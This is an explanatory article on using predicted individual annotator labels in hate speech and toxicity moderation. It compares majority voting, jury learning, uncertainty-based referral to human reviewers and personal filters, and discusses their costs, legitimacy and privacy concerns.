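|---|---|---|
| Majority of all annotators | 3 of 10 "hateful" | The post stays up |
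| Majority within the targeted group | 2 of 2 "hateful" | The platform removes the post |
| Referral to a human unless at least eight agree | 7 to 3 | A moderator decides |
| Personal filter | One user's predicted label | The post disappears only for users who would call it hateful |

If the moderation decision follows the majority of the predicted labels, minority annotators can be outvoted again, which is the problem that led researchers to model individuals. On a panel of ten with two minority members, those two would need four of the other eight to agree with them to form a majority.

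The targeted-group rule avoids this but depends on only two predictions. If each prediction has an 80 per cent chance of matching the annotator's real label, independently of the others, there is a 36 per cent chance that at least one of the two annotators would have said "not hateful", leaving a tie or reversing the verdict. The chance that six or more of all ten annotators would have said "hateful" is only 9 per cent. The platform also has to work out whom the post targets, and the system that Fleisig, Abebe and Klein built for this often made mistakes.

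Under any of these rules, a label of "hateful" may not mean that the item should be removed. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, describe an experiment in which people judged either whether an item had certain features or whether the same item broke a rule. They were less willing to say that an item broke a rule than that it had the relevant features. An annotator who calls the joke hateful might still object to its removal.

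### How jury learning works

A platform could give each group any share of the vote, from counting everyone equally to counting only the targeted group. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for choosing those shares openly. A moderator fills a jury, usually of twelve seats, by specifying traits for each seat, such as "Black" or "conservative woman". The system finds matching annotators in the training data and predicts how each of them would rate a comment.

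The researchers trained the model on Kumar's toxicity dataset, which has ratings from 0 to 4. The model combines an embedding of the comment, from a version of BERT trained on tweets, with embeddings of the annotator and each of the annotator's groups, and passes them through a "deep and cross network", a design from recommendation systems. The cross part multiplies features, so it can represent someone who is strict about one topic and lenient about another. The deep part is a stack of ordinary layers. The researchers trained everything together for two passes through the data, then froze the language model, which overfits quickly, and trained the rest for eight more passes.

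On new comments, the model predicted individual ratings with a mean absolute error of 0.61, compared with 0.81 for a version without annotator IDs and 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that gives one rating per comment. For Black annotators, the error was 0.65, compared with 1.12 for the ordinary classifier, and for Asian annotators it was 0.62, compared with 0.83. For comments rated by ten people, the model's error in predicting their average rating was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier.

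One random draw of twelve people could be unusual, so the system draws many juries that fit the specification (100 in the experiments). It averages the predicted ratings within each jury and takes the median of these averages as the verdict. The comment is classified as toxic if the median is at least 1 ("slightly toxic"). A few unusual juries hardly affect the median, but a model error that affects the predictions for most jurors would still change the verdict. The moderator also sees how many juries reached each verdict, along with the individual jurors and their past labels.

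The verdict on the joke depends on how many seats the minority gets. Suppose everyone in the minority and one in eight of the other annotators would call it hateful. A jury of 12 with k seats for the minority then casts k + (12 − k)/8 "hateful" votes on average. That is 5.9 votes with five seats and 6.75 with six, so the minority needs half the jury to win. Even then, 45 per cent of juries would split six to six. The median jury would cast seven "hateful" votes, and the moderator could see how close the verdict was.

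The system can automatically search for a jury composition that reverses the verdict while changing the current composition as little as possible. If group k has p_k seats now and p*_k seats in the new jury, the search minimizes Σ(p_k − p*_k)² while keeping the total number of seats fixed. Gordon and colleagues call the result a counterfactual jury. A moderator can also make the jury's composition depend on the comment, for example by reserving four seats for women when a discussion concerns women's rights.

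### The juries that moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 content moderators, nearly all from the chat platform Discord, to design a jury for an imaginary social network, and could analyse 16 of the juries. An ordinary classifier's implicit jury is the people who labelled its training data, and in this case 74 per cent of them were white. Compared with that jury, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members, who held about three quarters of the seats, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. Thirteen moderators said they had aimed for diversity or equal representation, and ten had prioritised groups that the sample comments targeted.

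The form may have encouraged this, because it listed seven racial categories, and someone who divided the seats evenly among them would choose a jury that was 86 per cent non-white.

The moderators' juries changed 13.6 per cent of the ordinary classifier's decisions on average, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points between moderators. The changes tended to affect divisive comments. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46.4 per cent of the time on comments whose verdict changed and 37.2 per cent of the time on the rest.

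However, the 13.6 per cent combines two effects, because the juries differed from the classifier in both the model and the set of people. To separate these effects, researchers could run the jury model with the dataset's default composition and count how many decisions still changed.

Newer models predict annotators at least as well as jury learning, which is now more than four years old. DEM-MoE, the mixture of experts by Xu and colleagues, matched or beat it across five datasets and trained about twice as fast. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* still supports the idea of choosing the jury. It warns that averaging all the annotator heads can erase minority predictions that individual heads have learned, and proposes testing jury-style weighting next. HateXplain has no demographic data, so that test needs another dataset.

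Demographics are weak predictors of one person's labels, but this matters less for juries, because a jury's verdict is an average and demographics are more useful for predicting averages.

### Which posts to send to a human

A split among the predictions is an obvious reason to ask a human, and annotator heads tend to split more on the hateful posts they miss than on harmless ones. In *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024) train one model to predict both toxicity and the amount of disagreement, without predicting individual labels. They then use conformal prediction, which checks the model against held-out posts to attach a margin of error to each output. For toxicity, this gives a set of labels that includes the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent of the time. A set containing both "toxic" and "not toxic"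 means that the prediction is uncertain. Moderators can adjust how much predicted disagreement triggers a review.

That setting matters because splits can be very common. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, had a language model judge 1,000 posts from five perspectives, such as preventing harm and protecting free expression. On 762 posts, fewer than four of the five perspectives agreed. Their sample was stratified, so ordinary posts would probably split less often, but few platforms could have humans review anywhere near three-quarters of their posts.

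Wawer and Chudziak therefore also compared the written reasons. Human annotators disagreed most about the 127 posts where the perspectives' reasons were similar but their verdicts differed. Combining reasons with verdicts identified the most disputed quarter of posts with an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for verdicts alone. The researchers haven't tested whether this helps professional moderators.

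Review may not be most useful for the most disputed posts. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) assigns a penalty to each action. If a share p of annotators call a comment toxic, the penalty is C_fn × p for leaving it up, C_fp × (1 − p) for removing it, and a flat C_h for referring it for review. The main example sets C_fn to 5, C_fp to 1 and C_h to 0.5, so leaving up a toxic comment is treated as five times as bad as removing a harmless one.

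| Share calling it toxic | Cost of leaving it up | Cost of removing it | Cost of referral | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.50 | leave up |
| 1/6 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 | refer |
| 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | refer |
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | remove or refer |
| 0.80 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 | remove |

The joke, in which 30% of annotators see harm, should go to a human reviewer. Leaving it up, as the majority rule would, has the highest expected loss. Review doesn't reduce the expected loss for an evenly divided comment, because removing the comment has no higher expected loss than reviewing it. Review reduces the expected loss most when one in six annotators sees harm.

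Yadav tested two signals for referral on 142,658 comments, using a cheap commercial model. The signals were how close the model's toxicity probability was to 0.5 and its average uncertainty on six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult. Uncertainty on the narrower questions was much better at identifying the comments that divided annotators, with an AUC of 0.75 against 0.46 for closeness to 0.5. But using it for referral reduced costs hardly more than random referral did, while using closeness to 0.5 clearly reduced them.

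That success was partly luck. The model overestimates toxicity, so a predicted probability of 0.5 corresponded to a real share of about 0.24, fairly near the point where review reduces expected cost the most. Yadav advises platforms with well-calibrated probabilities to refer for review the comments whose best automatic action has the highest expected cost.

On Kang and Mussmann's vote-based scale, wrongly removing the joke would carry a penalty of 0.69, less than a third of the penalty for removing a post that all ten annotators consider harmless. Their method assumes that the majority is right about the joke, while Yadav's treats the share of annotators who call it toxic as the probability that it is toxic. Neither method specifies which annotators to count. Both annotators from the targeted group call the joke toxic, so if only they were counted, the penalty for removal under Yadav's formula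 would be zero.

Referral doesn't end the disagreement either. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, examined 4.3 million entries in the moderation logs of 24 Reddit communities and found that moderators disputed one case in seven. If a single moderator rules on the joke, the decision may depend on who is on duty. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, suggest sending uncertain posts to the reviewers whose judgement the model is least likely to reproduce. They also found that when language models chose a label that no annotator had, larger models were more confident than smaller ones. A system that refers only low-confidence posts could miss such cases.

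All these schemes are limited by reviewers' time. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulates a system that ranks tweets by predicted hatefulness and sends only the top share to humans. Among the top 0.5 per cent of tweets, 38 per cent were offensive but didn't attack a protected group, so reviewers would spend much of their time on posts that a hate speech policy doesn't cover.

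### Filters for one user

A personal filter doesn't require users to agree on what they want to see. In *Agent-Based User-Adaptive Filtering for Categorized Harassing Communication* (2026), each participant judged 75 harassing tweets, and some wanted to filter none of them while others wanted to filter all.

In *Who Decides What Is Harmful?*, Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues (2026) built a filter that stores a user's tolerance for ten aspects of harmful content, such as insults, violence and dehumanisation. The filter lowers a threshold when the user flags a milder post than expected, and raises it when the user accepts a harsher one. Several prompted language models then use this profile to judge each new post. For 100 annotators from the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, macro F1 was 81.5, compared with 61.8 for one filter applied to everyone and 74.5 for a single prompt with the same profile.

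The filter hid 750 of the 752 posts that the annotators had called hateful, but also 311 of the 950 they had accepted, or about a third. The gain may also be overstated, because the researchers probably built the profiles from some of the labels they tested on. The test used 1,702 labels, about 17 per annotator, and each annotator had given only 10 to 25. In a separate experiment with held-out labels, the personal filter beat the universal one after only two labels per user, which is better evidence that personal settings help.

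Similar settings could control what a language model writes. *Beyond a Global Norm* (Diaconescu, Slănină et al., 2026) compared seven ways of adapting a model's answers to a user's sensitivity without retraining the model. All seven brought the answers' toxicity closer to that of answers the user had preferred, reducing the error by 28 to 47 per cent. The most effective method added safety instructions and examples to the prompt, but it was among the least personalised because it made the text milder for everyone. It also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge.

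A weakness of the sensitivity profiles in that study is that they partly measure exposure. A user's score for insults, for example, is the average insult level of the answers they rated, with more weight on answers they disliked. If two users dislike everything equally, the one who has seen more insults gets a higher score.

People seem to want this kind of control. *Take the Power Back* (2026) cites a survey of 984 US adults who preferred personal moderation tools to moderation by the platform, and notes that platforms have added such features. But these tools make work for users. According to *Promptimizer* (2025), people often start with only a vague idea of what they want to filter and refine it after noticing mistakes in their feeds, so they have to read some of the posts they wanted to avoid. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) describes a tool that alters distressing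 content instead of removing it and lets users share their filters. Gajewska and colleagues similarly propose that users subscribe to profiles maintained by civil society groups, while the platform keeps enforcing a minimum standard against severe abuse.

None of these studies reports that a platform has used predicted individual labels to decide which posts to remove. The jury experiment used an imaginary platform, and the others used existing datasets or simulations. Platforms' existing personal settings aren't evidence of such use either, because a setting such as a list of blocked words needs no model of annotators.

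### Objections and replies

A moderation rule that applies to everyone needs one answer, even when annotators disagree. Fleisig and colleagues argue that societies agree on fair terms of cooperation without agreeing on every value, and that disagreement doesn't rule out a single decision. Predicting individual labels lets a platform see whom its decision overrules and compare different rules before adopting one, but it doesn't determine which rule is right. Fleisig and colleagues also point out that researchers have few ways to judge a model's single output other than comparing it with the majority label. A jury that corrects the majority scores worse on that comparison.

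Personal filters only partly avoid the need for one answer. A filter can hide a hateful post from its target, but the post can still turn other people against them. Fleisig and colleagues also argue that personalisation can do harm, for instance by supporting misinformation that a user already believes, so someone still has to decide where it is appropriate.

A system that keeps every annotator's view also keeps the prejudiced ones. In the experiments by Sap and colleagues, workers with racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, and an accurate model of those workers would reproduce their ratings. Gordon and colleagues accept that a jury of racists would produce racist decisions. Majority voting also counts prejudiced annotators' votes, and it protects the people targeted only if those annotators are a minority. Fleisig and colleagues recommend that dataset builders state in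 advance which disagreements they will accept. A platform could use such limits to exclude some views, but it would have to defend the limits publicly.

Choosing the jury is also a value judgement. A platform could pick jurors who approve of what it already wanted to do, then blame the jury for the result. Gordon and colleagues raise this danger and insist that the platform remains responsible. They propose that platforms publish the composition of their juries, let anyone try out alternatives, and let affected people challenge the choice of jurors, as lawyers can in American courts. Their main defence is that whoever recruits the annotators for an ordinary classifier already makes such a choice, and users can't see it.

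Publishing the jury's composition still may not make its verdict legitimate. The jurors are predictions about people who labelled some comments for pay and may not know that a platform is using their simulated votes. The simulated jurors can't discuss a case or change their minds. Lowmanstone and colleagues also found that the predictions are least reliable for annotators who often disagree with others, the people a carefully chosen jury is supposed to include. Fairness tests don't establish legitimacy either, because, as Xu and Jurgens observe, most of them describe differences between groups without a standard for which differences would be unfair.

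Choosing jurors by race, politics or sexual orientation requires sensitive data about them. Gordon and colleagues warn that an attacker could recover such details from a model or link them to other records. Removing names offers little protection, since nearly every full set of survey answers in the toxicity dataset was unique. A personal filter creates a similar risk for users, because its profile records what distresses them. Fleisig and colleagues suggest collecting less data, training with methods that protect privacy, and giving communities control over data about them. Platforms could also group annotators by how they label instead of asking demographic questions, but a moderator then couldn't reserve jury seats for the people a post targets.

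A platform that wants the views of targeted groups has to ask their members to read abuse aimed at them. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* calls for fair pay, voluntary participation, clear warnings and mental health support. Fleisig and colleagues add that the work may be an unfair burden if the group doesn't get a better service in return. A model can reduce exposure to abuse by predicting a person's labels for thousands of posts they never have to read. But it will still need new labels as slurs and coded language change, and someone will still have to read each post it refers to a human.
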